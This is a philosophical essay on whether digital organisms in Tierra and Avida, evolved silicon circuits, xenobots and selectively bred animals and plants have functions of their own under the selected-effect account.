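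### When copying is real

Harnad's examples, heat and motion through space, suit his purpose because a computer's symbols don't acquire these properties by representing them. Comparing two ways of simulating rabbits helps show whether the same is true of copying.

A simple model might represent the size of a rabbit population with a single number. When the population grows from 500 to 510, the computer changes that number but creates nothing that corresponds to each new rabbit, so nothing in the model could have a rabbit's traits.

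A richer model might keep a separate record for each rabbit, including its running speed, and give faster rabbits more offspring. Whenever a rabbit breeds, the computer makes a new record and copies the parent's speed into it. The records and the copying are real, and if there is room for only so many records, they also compete. No rabbit actually runs, so high numbers spread through the memory because they make the program's formula give a higher result. If those numbers have a function, it is to raise that result.

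Even when Harnad is right that a simulated trait is not the real trait, something in the computer may still have a function that the biological description gets wrong. Biological descriptions of Bedau and Packard's simulated bugs need the same caution. The program contains no food, and a gene that helps a bug "find food" changes numbers that affect whether the program keeps and copies the bug's record.

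The parasite's call passes this test unusually well. On the selected-effect account, its function is to run a copying routine in another program's block. The copying literally happens in the computer, so this description would still be accurate if Ray had never used "parasite", which is a comparison with animals, or any other biological word.

Harnad might reply that the copying is also a matter of interpretation, because a memory cell holds an electric charge, and to call the charge a 1 is to read it as a symbol. The name is a convention, and engineers could exchange 0 and 1 throughout. But the circuits that read the cell respond differently to charges above and below a threshold, whatever anyone calls them. When Tierra copies an instruction, the states of five cells determine the states of five others, so if the original had been different, the copy would have been different too. This is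 copying in the sense that Millikan's definition requires, and it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the charges as symbols.

John Searle makes the more radical objection that computation itself is observer-relative. He has suggested that under some description even the molecules in a wall are running a word-processing program. If so, one could also find Tierra's parasites in a wall. But one would have to invent the correspondence after observing the molecules, and it would fail as soon as anyone intervened. In a real computer, changing a single bit in the marks a parasite uses to call its host's copying code stops the parasite from reproducing, whereas changing the matching molecules in the wall would have no such systematic result.

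It is less clear that a program in Tierra has real boundaries. Its instructions are in one part of the computer's memory and the contents of its virtual processor are in another, so it is even more scattered than in Olson's picture. Still, Ray's rules about which programs may write where give each program's block of memory a boundary that makes a difference. Like a fence around sheep, this boundary is artificial but really does separate what is inside from what is outside.

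The competition is also real, because a program that occupies part of Tierra's limited memory keeps another program out. Ray could have provided more memory, just as a fish keeper could buy a bigger tank, but in both cases the shortage affects which individuals leave descendants.

Suppose a clerk ran Tierra by hand, following the simulator's rules to write and erase marks on a sheet of paper. Harnad could reasonably say that nothing on the paper is alive. Yet marks of one kind would spread because they led the clerk to copy them, even if the clerk didn't know what a parasite was. On Millikan's account the marks could have functions, as words do even though people do all the copying. It is hard to accept that words have functions while insisting that the clerk's marks can't, though some readers will take this result as a reason to reject the account.

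If this is right, a bit pattern in memory can have functions of its own without being alive, which may require other things, such as a metabolism. The argument depends on the selected-effect account, under which being copied for an effect is enough to have a function. Someone who thinks that only living things and what they make can have functions of their own will first need to decide whether digital organisms are alive.

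### Simulating evolution and being an instance of it

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1994), Ray later drew his own distinction between simulating life and instantiating it. In a simulation, the data in the computer represent something else, such as a population of animals. In an instantiation, they represent nothing else, and Ray regards them as living forms in their own right.

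Tierra's programs don't represent anything else, which removes a reason for calling them mere simulations but isn't a reason for calling them life. The 45-instruction parasite, for example, doesn't represent any wild species, so nobody can object that it is only a model of one. But the data in a payroll program's temporary storage may not represent any organism either, and they aren't alive.

The philosopher Robert Pennock, who worked with Avida's researchers, asks instead whether the *evolution* is real. He argues in *Models, Simulations, Instantiations, and Evidence* (2007) that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that practical purposes determine which properties are relevant. Whether a system is a simulation of something or another instance of it can therefore depend on the context. Pennock concludes that systems such as Tierra and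 Avida simulate organic evolution in one sense, but are instances of evolution in another.

Both sides can seem right because whether Avida is a simulation depends on what it is used to study. A biologist who uses Avida to learn about bacteria is simulating bacteria, and leaves out almost everything about them. The same biologist may want to know what happens whenever things copy themselves with errors and compete. Avida's programs do both, so for that purpose they are a real case rather than a simulation of one. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, published by the International Society for Artificial Life, compares this with evolution in plants, which nobody calls a simulation of evolution in animals.

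Plants and animals are related and made of the same kinds of molecules, so the comparison will persuade only those who already define evolution without reference to molecules. But that definition predates computer science. Darwin knew nothing of DNA, and his theory requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, whatever the material.

Pennock's appeal to context need not threaten the claim that digital organisms have intrinsic functions. If our purposes determined whether Tierra contains evolution or only a simulation of it, then functions that depend on evolution would be observer-relative. But anyone who accepts Pennock's view can say that our purposes determine only which question we are asking, not its answer.

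Once someone has defined evolution, whether Tierra's programs vary, inherit traits and differ in success is a fact about Tierra. Similarly, what counts as tall depends on whether we are discussing jockeys or basketball players, but a person's height is the same either way.

According to *The New Atlantis*, Pennock finds it increasingly difficult to doubt that digital organisms are alive. His argument about evolution doesn't depend on their being alive, and it is more convincing without that claim.

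### Circuits evolved in real silicon

Some experiments use evolution without simulation. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a physical chip and tested every candidate by measuring what the chip did. He describes the work in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose behaviour and connections are set by bits that a user loads into it. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock, and a cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second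 per cycle.

An ordinary computer started with a population of 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string into the chip, played the chip bursts of both tones, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between them. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which the computer produced by recombination and mutation. Within about 5,000 generations, the chip distinguished the two tones almost perfectly.

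Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which ones the circuit needed. The circuit worked less well when he did this to certain cells, fewer than half of the hundred. A few of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output. They presumably influenced their neighbours through a physical side effect, such as a disturbance in the power supply. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded the same bits into a different part of the chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about ten degrees Celsius.

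This circuit detects tones whether or not anyone interprets it that way, because real signals enter the chip and a real voltage comes out. Harnad's objection doesn't apply, since the chip is a physical tone detector rather than a description of one.

Yet the copying took place in the memory of an ordinary computer, as it does in Tierra. The strings were data, and a program copied them. If copying bits in a computer were only a representation of copying, the chip's abilities would have no real history of selection behind them, and it would be hard to explain why the chip can tell the tones apart. So a sceptic about digital organisms has to object to what the bits do between one copying and the next, rather than to the copying itself.

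Suppose Thompson had scored the strings with a circuit simulator instead of a chip. Strings would have spread because they made a program calculate two different voltages. That might have been their function, but telling tones apart would not have been, because there would have been no tones. Replacing the simulator with a chip changes what the functions are, as the records of rabbits also suggested, but not whether there is anything to have them. For the parasite's call, there is nothing comparable to replace, because the call was selected for its effect on other bits that are already in memory.

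The experiment also shows that whether a thing is physical is a separate question from whose purposes it serves. Thompson's circuit is physical, but he decided that it should distinguish two tones, so that function seems to come from him. The parasite exists only in a virtual computer, but Ray never rewarded parasitism, so its function does not seem to come from him.

Thompson's test shows directly what some of the cells contribute now, but it is weaker evidence of selected-effect functions, even for the cells with no wired path to the output. These cells would have such functions if earlier circuits scored better because of them. That is likely where holding a cell's output constant does a lot of harm, but a cell can also become necessary by accident, after the rest of the circuit has adjusted to it.

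In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) describe a later attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly varying voltage. They used a board on which a computer could open and close switches between transistors, and rewarded the circuits for an oscillating output. Unexpectedly, one circuit produced this output by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers rather than generating the oscillation itself. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

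Bird and Layzell had not provided or planned for a radio sensor. They point out that this could not have happened in a simulation, because simulated circuits can respond only to what the programmer has included, and nobody simulating an oscillator would think to include the laboratory's stray radio waves. Ray designed Tierra to run the same way on any computer, so a Tierran program can't evolve to exploit the temperature of a memory chip. It can surprise Ray, as the parasites did, but only by using instructions and rules that he supplied.

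That does limit what digital organisms can evolve to do, but it is no reason to think that what they do is imaginary. Fish in a sealed tank also have fewer opportunities than fish in the sea, and what they do is still real.

Whether a function is borrowed is harder to decide for the radio than for the tone detector. The settings that connected the amplifier to its aerial survived because they brought in a signal, so receiving radio waves is arguably their selected-effect function. Bird and Layzell chose oscillation as the target output, and reception was rewarded only because it produced that output. But they did not choose reception, and it was not the kind of solution they had wanted.

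## Avida: a logic operation that the experimenters rewarded

Bird and Layzell rewarded an oscillating output and evolved a radio receiver. In the best-known Avida experiment, the researchers also chose the rewards in advance, and nearly half of the populations in their main set evolved the hardest logic operation that was rewarded.

The physicist Chris Adami began building Avida in the early 1990s, after coming across Ray's work on Tierra. According to O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), Adami wanted a system he could experiment on the way the microbiologist Richard Lenski experiments on bacteria. Adami considers Avida's ability to reward programs for performing computations its most important difference from Tierra. Avida's programs still copy themselves, but by default they can't run code in one another's memory, so parasites like Tierra's can't evolve.

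### Energy for the right answer

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 were repeats of one instruction that did nothing. Each position could hold any of 26 instructions. Each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into another, and each offspring had a 0.05 chance of gaining an instruction and the same chance of losing one. Offspring of the original program therefore had an average of 0.225 mutations (50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05).

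The programs lived on a grid with 3,600 places. A new program went into its parent's place or one of the eight around it, and destroyed whatever was there. Success depended on copying faster than the neighbours, and so on processor time, which Lenski and colleagues treat as energy. (Adami compares it to the energy microbes get from chemical reactions, though whether Avida's programs have anything like a metabolism is a separate question.) A program received time in proportion to its length multiplied by its "merit", a number that rose when it performed certain logic operations. Its expected rate of reproduction was

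fitness = (length × merit) / (instructions executed to produce one offspring)

The ancestor executed 189 instructions to produce an offspring and could perform no logic operations.

To perform a logic operation, a program had to take in 32-bit strings and output the correct answer. EQU, short for "equals", gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The table shows the nine rewarded operations, applied for brevity to the four-bit strings X = 0011 and Y = 0101.

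| Operation | Output | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT (of X) | 1100 | 2 |
| NAND | 1110 | 2 |
| AND | 0001 | 4 |
| OR_N (X or not Y) | 1011 | 4 |
| OR | 0111 | 8 |
| AND_N (X and not Y) | 0010 | 8 |
| NOR | 1000 | 16 |
| XOR | 0110 | 16 |
| EQU | 1001 | 32 |

Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives a 0 where both inputs are 1, and a 1 everywhere else. A program has to build all the other operations out of it, and the reward is 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands that will do the job. EQU needs five:

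1. X nand Y = 1110
2. X nand 1110 = 1101
3. Y nand 1110 = 1011
4. 1101 nand 1011 = 0110
5. 0110 nand 0110 = 1001

Step 1 gives NAND and step 4 gives XOR, so a program that already performs simpler operations has some of the parts of EQU. A program also needs instructions to move strings and output the result. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

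Avida compared a program's output with the correct answer and did not examine the code that produced it. A single wrong bit out of 32 meant no reward, and a program could be rewarded for each operation only once in its life.

### How often EQU evolved

When Avida rewarded all nine operations, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once for every combination, so no particular simpler operation was necessary. But when Avida rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, although they produced more distinct programs on average than the populations rewarded for all nine operations.

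The researchers rewarded useful steps on the way to EQU, which could look like rigging the result. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, since it says that complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful for something. O'Neill quotes a broader complaint from the biologist Francisco Ayala: "Computers can give you only what you put in." The researchers put in a test for EQU but no code for performing it. Different populations evolved different code, and the first programs to perform EQU needed from 17 to 43 instructions to do it.

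As a group, NAND and the other simple operations were indispensable to the evolution of EQU, but that doesn't mean their function was to make EQU possible. Selection kept NAND because it doubled a program's merit at the time. Its later usefulness in building EQU can't explain why earlier programs with NAND did well.

### One line of descent

Lenski and colleagues traced the most common final program in one population back to its ancestor through 344 steps. Each step was a birth at which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111.

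The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced these one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, and 35 of the replacements left the program unable to perform EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations. Twenty-seven of the 35 had arisen during evolution, and all but one of these were in place before any program in the line performed EQU.

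The mutation that produced EQU also destroyed the program's ability to perform AND. Gaining EQU multiplied merit by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so merit rose eightfold if nothing else changed.

One step earlier, a mutation had knocked out NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged genotype. On the selected-effect account the mutation caused a plain malfunction, because the code had spread partly by performing NAND and could no longer do so. Yet the first program to perform EQU depended on this mutation, and lost EQU when the researchers reversed it. Counting both losses, that program had 32/(4 × 2) = 4 times the merit of its grandparent. The grandparent is the fairer comparison, because almost none of the program's competitors had the damaged genotype.

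### Why this is good evidence of a function

As in Tierra, researchers can trace a program's ancestry and disable its instructions one at a time. They also know the reward for each operation, so they can work out what would have happened to a mutation if it had lacked one of its effects.

That calculation matters because a trait can spread because of something else that comes with it. Lenski and colleagues examined the mutation that produced EQU in each of the 23 populations that evolved it. Twenty of these mutations would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, usually because they damaged something else the program did. In the case above, losing AND would have cut merit to a quarter. So in those 20 populations, the mutation's other effects can't explain its success. The other three mutations would have been beneficial even without the reward, so EQU was only part of the reason they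 succeeded.

There is also good evidence that selection preserved EQU afterwards. At the stated rate of copying errors, about 8 per cent of offspring would have an error in at least one of 35 necessary instructions. If nothing removed the damaged programs, only about one lineage in 6,000 would keep all 35 unaltered for a hundred generations. EQU lasted to the end of the experiment, thousands of generations later, because programs that lost it were at a great disadvantage.

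Knocking out one instruction at a time can undercount the instructions that contribute to EQU, as the researchers point out. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest program they could write. But the program contained redundancy. Disabling either of two instructions did no harm while the other still worked, so neither was counted.

The rewards are also very large by biological standards. A program that performs all nine operations has its merit multiplied by 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, whereas a beneficial mutation in a living organism more typically improves reproduction by a few per cent. In runs where every operation raised fitness by 7.5 per cent or less, selection neither spread the operations nor preserved those that had already evolved, so whether they persisted depended on chance. The 2003 results are therefore a poor guide to how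 quickly complex features evolve in nature. The size of the rewards doesn't weaken the results as evidence of function, since a 32-fold reward makes it easier to tell selection from luck.

The simpler operations require more caution, because most of them eventually arise by mutation even in populations that get no reward for them, and some become fairly common by chance. So the fact that a program performs NAND doesn't show that it has code *for* performing NAND.

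Like the first parasite in Tierra, the first program to perform EQU had no ancestors that had benefited from doing so. Many of its parts had functions, because selection had favoured them for their roles in simpler operations, but performing EQU was not yet one of those functions. Because the program had a fourfold advantage over its competitors, performing EQU would soon have become a function in its descendants.

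### What exactly is the code for?

The 35 instructions turn two strings into a third. Because the third string matches the answer Avida checks for, the program gets extra processor time and can make more copies of itself. Selection favoured the code for all of these effects, so it isn't obvious which one is its function.

Philosophers call this the problem of functional indeterminacy, and have discussed it mainly when asking what animals' inner states represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two versions. One concerns properties that always occur together. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. Jerry Fodor argued that if all the small, dark, moving things near the frog were flies, and all flies were small, dark and moving, the frog's evolutionary history would not determine which of the two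 it has a detector for. The other version concerns chains of effects. Karen Neander imagined antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them climb higher to better pasture, which made them healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for each of these effects.

The answer affects what counts as failure. Suppose the researchers stopped rewarding EQU halfway through a run. The code would compute the same strings as before but would no longer gain processor time by doing so. It would still be performing its function if that function is to compute EQU, but not if it is to gain processor time, even though nothing in the code had broken.

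Many philosophers have tried to settle such cases with Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. He illustrates it with a toy in which only the smallest balls can fall through the holes, and the smallest balls all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because their size gets them through. The distinction works well for side effects in Avida. Programs unable to perform the AND operation spread through the case-study population, but there was no selection *for* that inability. The distinction is less helpful for the chain from EQU to processor time to offspring, because every link contributed to the code's success.

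In *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, Goode and Griffiths (1995) object to this use of the distinction. They think descriptions of a trait's function at different levels are often complementary, and that philosophers have mistaken them for rivals. Artiga replies in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that both the argument and this criticism of it misuse Sober's idea.

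Other proposals choose a link in the chain or combine several, and although their authors had frogs in mind, most have a counterpart in Avida:

- Neander appeals to what a mechanism can respond to. A frog's visual system reacts to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for detecting nutrition. The code for EQU responds to the bits in its input strings, and nothing in it responds to how much processor time the program has. This favours computing EQU.
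- Millikan asks what has to be present for the system that uses a signal to do its job. The frog's tongue-snapping is there to provide food, so the signal means "frog food". A similar emphasis on the benefit would favour gaining processor time.
- Nicholas Agar includes all the relevant properties, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". The code's function would then be to gain processor time by computing EQU.
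- Daniel Dennett and others accept that some cases have no determinate answer and see no harm in it.

Goode and Griffiths's suggestion fits the way biologists talk. Biologists say both that the heart is for pumping blood and that it is for supplying the body with oxygen. They don't treat these as competing claims, because the heart supplies oxygen by pumping blood. Similarly, the code gains processor time by computing EQU.

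If we have to choose one effect as the code's function, computing EQU is a better choice than gaining processor time. All nine operations bring processor time, so that effect doesn't distinguish the code for EQU from the code for NAND. Computing EQU is also what fails first when someone disables one of the 35 instructions. The program loses processor time only because its output is wrong.

An early experiment shows how a case without this extra link would look. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) wanted programs that could add two numbers, which takes at least two instructions for reading and one for writing. They gave programs extra time for each reading or writing instruction, up to three of each. A third reading instruction could therefore gain a program more time than it used, without helping it add. If the instruction spread for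 that reason, its function was to gain time by reading, even if the researchers had hoped it would lead to addition.

### Computing EQU or passing the check

That leaves the question of whether the code is for computing EQU or only for producing an output that passes Avida's check. If the test is badly designed, a program can pass it without computing EQU. For example, if Avida always supplied the same two strings, a program could evolve to output one fixed answer without comparing anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases in which evolution met the stated criteria of a test but defeated its purpose.

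That trick would fail with varying inputs. A random guess at 32 bits is right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so if code passes generation after generation, its output must depend on the inputs in the right way, and it passes because it computes EQU.

The name "EQU" still depends on a convention. If engineers swapped the labels 0 and 1 throughout, the same physical process would count as XOR. But, as with the copying of bits in Tierra, the process would not change, and its outputs would still bring processor time. So the function can be intrinsic even though its name is conventional. It is a separate question whether the function is also borrowed, given that people chose which outputs to reward.

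### When the rewards change

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on Avida populations in which the rewards kept reversing. In one state of the environment, performing NOT or AND doubled a program's merit, while performing NAND or AND_N multiplied it by 0.8. The other state swapped these rewards and penalties. The environment switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, depending on the experiment, for about 30,000 generations.

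When the environment switches, code that performs NOT starts to harm the organism that carries it. Past selection is not always enough to give a trait a function. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, even though its ancestors' forelimbs were. If any past selection were enough, the code would still have the function of performing NOT. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection counts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

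The account gives no exact point at which a function lapses after selection stops favouring it. After 300 generations of penalties, it seems reasonable to call any remaining code for NOT vestigial, like an emu's wings. But if rewards and penalties alternate every 30 generations, selection has both favoured and opposed NOT in the recent past, so it is unclear whether the code still has its function. The same vagueness arises in biology, but in Avida a researcher can produce it by changing one setting.

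The way the programs evolved also makes the question harder. Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program at the end of each run, made every version of it that differed by one or two instructions, and counted the versions perfectly suited to the opposite state of the environment. The median was about 45,800 in populations whose environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300 generations, and 1 when the first set of rewards had never changed. In the populations that had experienced switching, many small mutations would therefore exchange a program's set of operations for the other set.

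Lying near the boundary might have the function of making it easy for descendants to switch. It might instead be left over from the last switch, since a program whose recent ancestors crossed the boundary will probably still be near it. The first explanation has some support, because the pattern built up gradually over many switches and then persisted. Populations with this history also adapted faster when the researchers changed the rate of switching. If this is a function, it differs from that of the code for EQU, which benefits the program that runs it. Being near the boundary benefits only those descendants that are born with the right mutation when the rewards change.

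## Dairy cows and seedless watermelons: when people do the selecting

Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs that performed EQU, much as a dairy farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk. If the farmer's purposes determine what the milk is for, the researchers' purposes presumably do the same for the EQU code. But if the milk has a function that doesn't come from the farmer, perhaps the code has one that doesn't come from the researchers.

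### Popa's argument from human goals

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, argues that artificial organisms pursue the goals of the people who make them. She is criticising an assumption common in artificial-life research, that artificial systems and living things differ only in degree in their autonomy. By autonomy she means acting to achieve goals in some environment, so it matters where the goals come from. Her argument has three steps:

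1. If the difference were only one of degree, similar explanations of behaviour would be available for artificial and living things.
2. Evolutionary history explains what a living thing's behaviour is for. No such explanation is available for artificial life, because it has no evolutionary history.
3. So the difference is not only one of degree.

In Popa's view, a research agenda takes the place of history in explaining what artificial organisms do. A butterfly has the colours of another species because those colours protected its ancestors from predators, and this explanation doesn't involve anyone's goals. An artificial organism, by contrast, behaves as it does because researchers wanted it to, so its apparent autonomy may be "a mere projection of human agency".

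Her main example is the xenobot, a small construct made of living frog cells, which Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2020. They used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best, to find designs for tasks such as moving around and transporting objects. They then assembled cells from early frog embryos by hand to match the designs. The researchers chose the tasks and hoped others would use the method to build living machines that deliver drugs or clean up the environment. These xenobots could not reproduce, so none of them inherited its way of moving from ancestors that had succeeded by moving that way.

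The designs had a history of selection even if the xenobots did not, but that history does not seem to give the xenobots' movement its function. The algorithm tested the designs in a simulation, which contained no cells and in which nothing really moved. The designs survived because they produced high scores, as did the running speeds in the records of simulated rabbits. Popa therefore seems right that the function of the movement comes from the researchers, since they were the ones who wanted real cells to move.

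Popa's second step fits Tierra and Avida much less well, because their programs have ancestors. She says in a footnote that artificial life able to reproduce might become "equivalent to selective breeding", so her view of breeding matters more for digital organisms than her view of xenobots.

Popa also discusses selection inside computers. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims bred images by having a person pick the most pleasing or interesting ones in each generation as parents of the next. Popa thinks we can't make sense of this selection without the goals of the person choosing. Automating the choice would not change this, because somebody would still have to decide what the algorithm should select for. On her view, a virtual entity survives because it meets the programmer's criterion, not because it belongs to a type that persisted through an effect of some trait.

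However, these two explanations are compatible. The code for EQU met Avida's criterion by computing EQU, and programs with that code multiplied as a result. The criterion explains why computing EQU was useful, just as birds' eyesight explains why a butterfly's colours are useful. In both cases, something outside the organism determines which effects help it, but the trait still spreads because of its effect. So Popa's objection has to rest on the fact that a person with a purpose wrote Avida's criterion.

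### Milk and nectar

Kingma thinks this fact makes no difference, because selection by people *is* natural selection. A Holstein cow produces far more milk than her calf needs, and Holsteins have outcompeted other cows because of this surplus. People feed, protect and breed them for their milk, as bees carry pollen for flowers that provide nectar and ants protect aphids that feed them a sweet discharge. A plant uses energy to make nectar, and the nectar's function is to attract an animal that helps the plant reproduce. Kingma concludes that the function of a Holstein's milk is likewise to attract human protection and help with reproduction, so the surplus has a function for the cow as well as for the farmer.

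She argues that anyone who accepts selection by bees but not by farmers is placing humans outside nature. She imagines that cows might describe the same history by saying they had domesticated *Homo sapiens*, favouring humans who could digest milk as adults and were therefore keener to look after cows.

Kingma thinks the point may be more intuitive for wheat. Other grasses scatter their seeds to the wind, but wheat's husk keeps its seeds together, which makes them easier to harvest. This helps wheat reproduce, because it now spreads mainly through people.

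Popa replies that the cows' version of the story leaves out intentions, since people intended cows to give more milk but cows did not intend people to digest it. She accepts that artificial selection involves biological functions, but says they are not the traits' proper functions, because people have modified or co-opted them for their own interests.

The difference in intentions is real, but "co-opted" describes the Holstein's surplus milk poorly. Farmers may have co-opted the milk that would otherwise have fed the calf, but the surplus exists because breeders favoured it, so it had no earlier function for them to take over.

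Selection by a mind also doesn't always make a trait somebody else's instrument. Peacocks' tails were selected by peahens' preferences, yet attracting peahens is a standard example of a biological function. Popa could answer that breeders plan for the next generation of cows, whereas peahens have no plans for the next generation of tails. This seems to be the important difference, and Kingma's comparison with bees leaves it out, because a bee takes nectar from a flower without trying to make next year's flowers produce more.

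But people also often select without a plan. On Eat This Podcast (2025), Robert Spengler, author of a book about how plants evolved to exploit humanity, distinguishes cultivation from domestication. Cultivation is what people do to maintain a population of plants or animals. Domestication is an evolutionary process that often results from cultivation. Spengler thinks that saying people "domesticated" a species wrongly suggests that they meant to.

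Wheat could have changed in this way. Farmers who sow part of last year's harvest favour plants that kept their seeds until harvest, because they never collect the seeds that fell. They want grain, and need not notice how firmly each plant holds its seeds. Popa's reply therefore works better for Holsteins than for wheat.

### Reproduction through other agents

A Holstein's mother is usually a Holstein too. A seedless watermelon has no offspring, so growers have to recreate it each time by crossing two parental lines that both have seeds.

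Kingma argues that a seedless watermelon's seedlessness still has a selected-effect function. People enjoyed earlier seedless watermelons, so they keep repeating the cross. The information needed to make another one is partly in the parent plants and partly in the growers' knowledge of which plants to cross. A seedless watermelon also *ought* to be seedless. Kingma points out that this standard can't come from the success of its parents, which have seeds, so it must come from the success of earlier seedless watermelons.

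She compares them with soldier ants, which typically leave reproduction to a queen. Soldiers that defend the colony well help their queen produce more soldiers like them. Their fighting traits clearly have biological functions, although the queen and her mates never had those traits.

The comparison mostly holds. A mutation that arises in a sterile soldier dies with her, as a mutation in a single seedless watermelon does. But a queen can pass a mutation to many soldiers, and a parental line of watermelons can pass one to many seedless fruits. In either case the mutation can spread if the sterile offspring do well, so sterility doesn't prevent seedlessness from having a function. The more important difference is that growers repeat the cross to get fruit without seeds, and no ant has a comparable plan.

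Kingma extends the argument to organisms built from scratch. She imagines engineers who follow published instructions for making a simple cell, add some fluorescent molecules, and succeed on their first attempt. Their cell has no living ancestor, but it is a modified copy of an earlier prototype, which came from trial, error and copying. On her view, the information has passed from one generation to the next through academic papers and people's minds, and this is enough for the cell's parts to have biological functions.

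But one can stretch the idea of selection too far. In the early twentieth century, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot counted intelligent design as a kind of selection. In *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson credits him with an early version of the selected-effect theory but rejects such a broad account of function. A designer who considers ten plans and builds one has made a selection, but no earlier copy of the thing has done anything yet. Kingma's imaginary cell is different only because its prototypes existed and engineers copied them for what they did.

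Tierra's parasites count as reproducing even under a less generous notion of reproduction. A parasite needs its host's copying routine, but the routine copies the parasite's own code, including any mutations. The host is more like a bee carrying a flower's pollen than a grower recreating a watermelon. Neural networks are more like the watermelon, because they depend on companies to copy them.

Kingma's view also implies that a trait can have a function even if it harms the animal that has it. People keep lines of the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse modified to develop cancer, because the mice get tumours. Developing tumours therefore helps the line to continue, and Kingma counts it as a function, although the mice are plainly ill. In *Disease, Dysfunction, and Synthetic Biology*, the philosopher Sune Holm treats such mice as an objection to explaining disease as a failure of selected-effect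 function. The objection is a good one against that account of disease, but it is weaker against the selected-effect account of function, which explains why a trait is there and does not require the trait to benefit its bearer.

### Only engineering functions?

Kingma says that Holm and John Basl both deny that selection by people is natural selection. They accept that it can give organisms functions, but only engineering functions like those of a tool.

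Holm's example of Arto is an imaginary organism that people have made to sustain itself and reproduce. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl argues that Arto's membrane has the function of filtering because people designed it, and he counts design as a form of artificial selection. Holm argues in *Organism and Artifact?* (2013) that accounts based on a thing's history are inadequate for designed organisms, and he defends an organisational account instead.

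Basl observes that the selection of artefacts need not involve variation, inheritance, or differences in reproductive success, the usual ingredients of natural selection. This is a good reason to distinguish natural selection from the invention of something like Arto, but not from breeding, which has all three, or from what happens in Avida. Basl describes breeding and computer simulations as artificial processes that "mimic natural selection", but it is unclear what breeding lacks that would make it only an imitation.

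Part of the disagreement is about the word "biological". Kingma suggests that it might simply describe the kind of thing that has the function. An organism's functions would then be biological and a car's would not, whoever or whatever did the selecting. By this standard, the code for EQU has a biological function only if Avida's programs are organisms. We can still ask whether the code's function derives from the researchers without deciding whether the programs are organisms.

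Calling a function artificial doesn't settle that question either. Basl himself thinks that artefacts and organisms can both have interests that don't derive from anyone else's. Sperber (2007) proposes in *Seedless Grapes* that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time. If so, a Holstein's milk can be both for attracting human help and for feeding humans, and Popa and Kingma may each be describing one of its functions correctly.

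### When breeders get what they didn't want

A breeder's reason for selecting a trait sometimes differs from the effect that made the trait spread. For the Holstein, the two match closely. Farmers wanted more milk, and cows that gave more had more calves as a result.

Poultry farmers who want as many eggs as possible can end up with fewer if they breed from the hens that lay the most. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. They peck at the other hens' feathers and even cannibalise them.

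*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports a related problem in a commercial line of hens. Over more than 20 years of selection, egg production rose significantly, but deaths from aggression and related injuries rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

Aggression may have spread because it helped a hen lay more eggs than her neighbours, perhaps by getting her more of the food. It would then have the selected-effect function of winning that competition, a function no breeder wanted. Alternatively, genes that increase laying might also increase aggression, making aggression a side effect. The rise in deaths fits either explanation. Establishing the function would require evidence that aggressive hens laid more *because* they were aggressive.

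Breeders can avoid the problem by selecting groups. William Muir housed hens in cages of nine, each holding the offspring of one father, and kept or rejected whole families according to how the group performed. Mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. By then it was similar to that of unselected hens living alone. Muir presumably wanted much the same as earlier breeders, but he got a very different result because he changed what made a hen's family successful.

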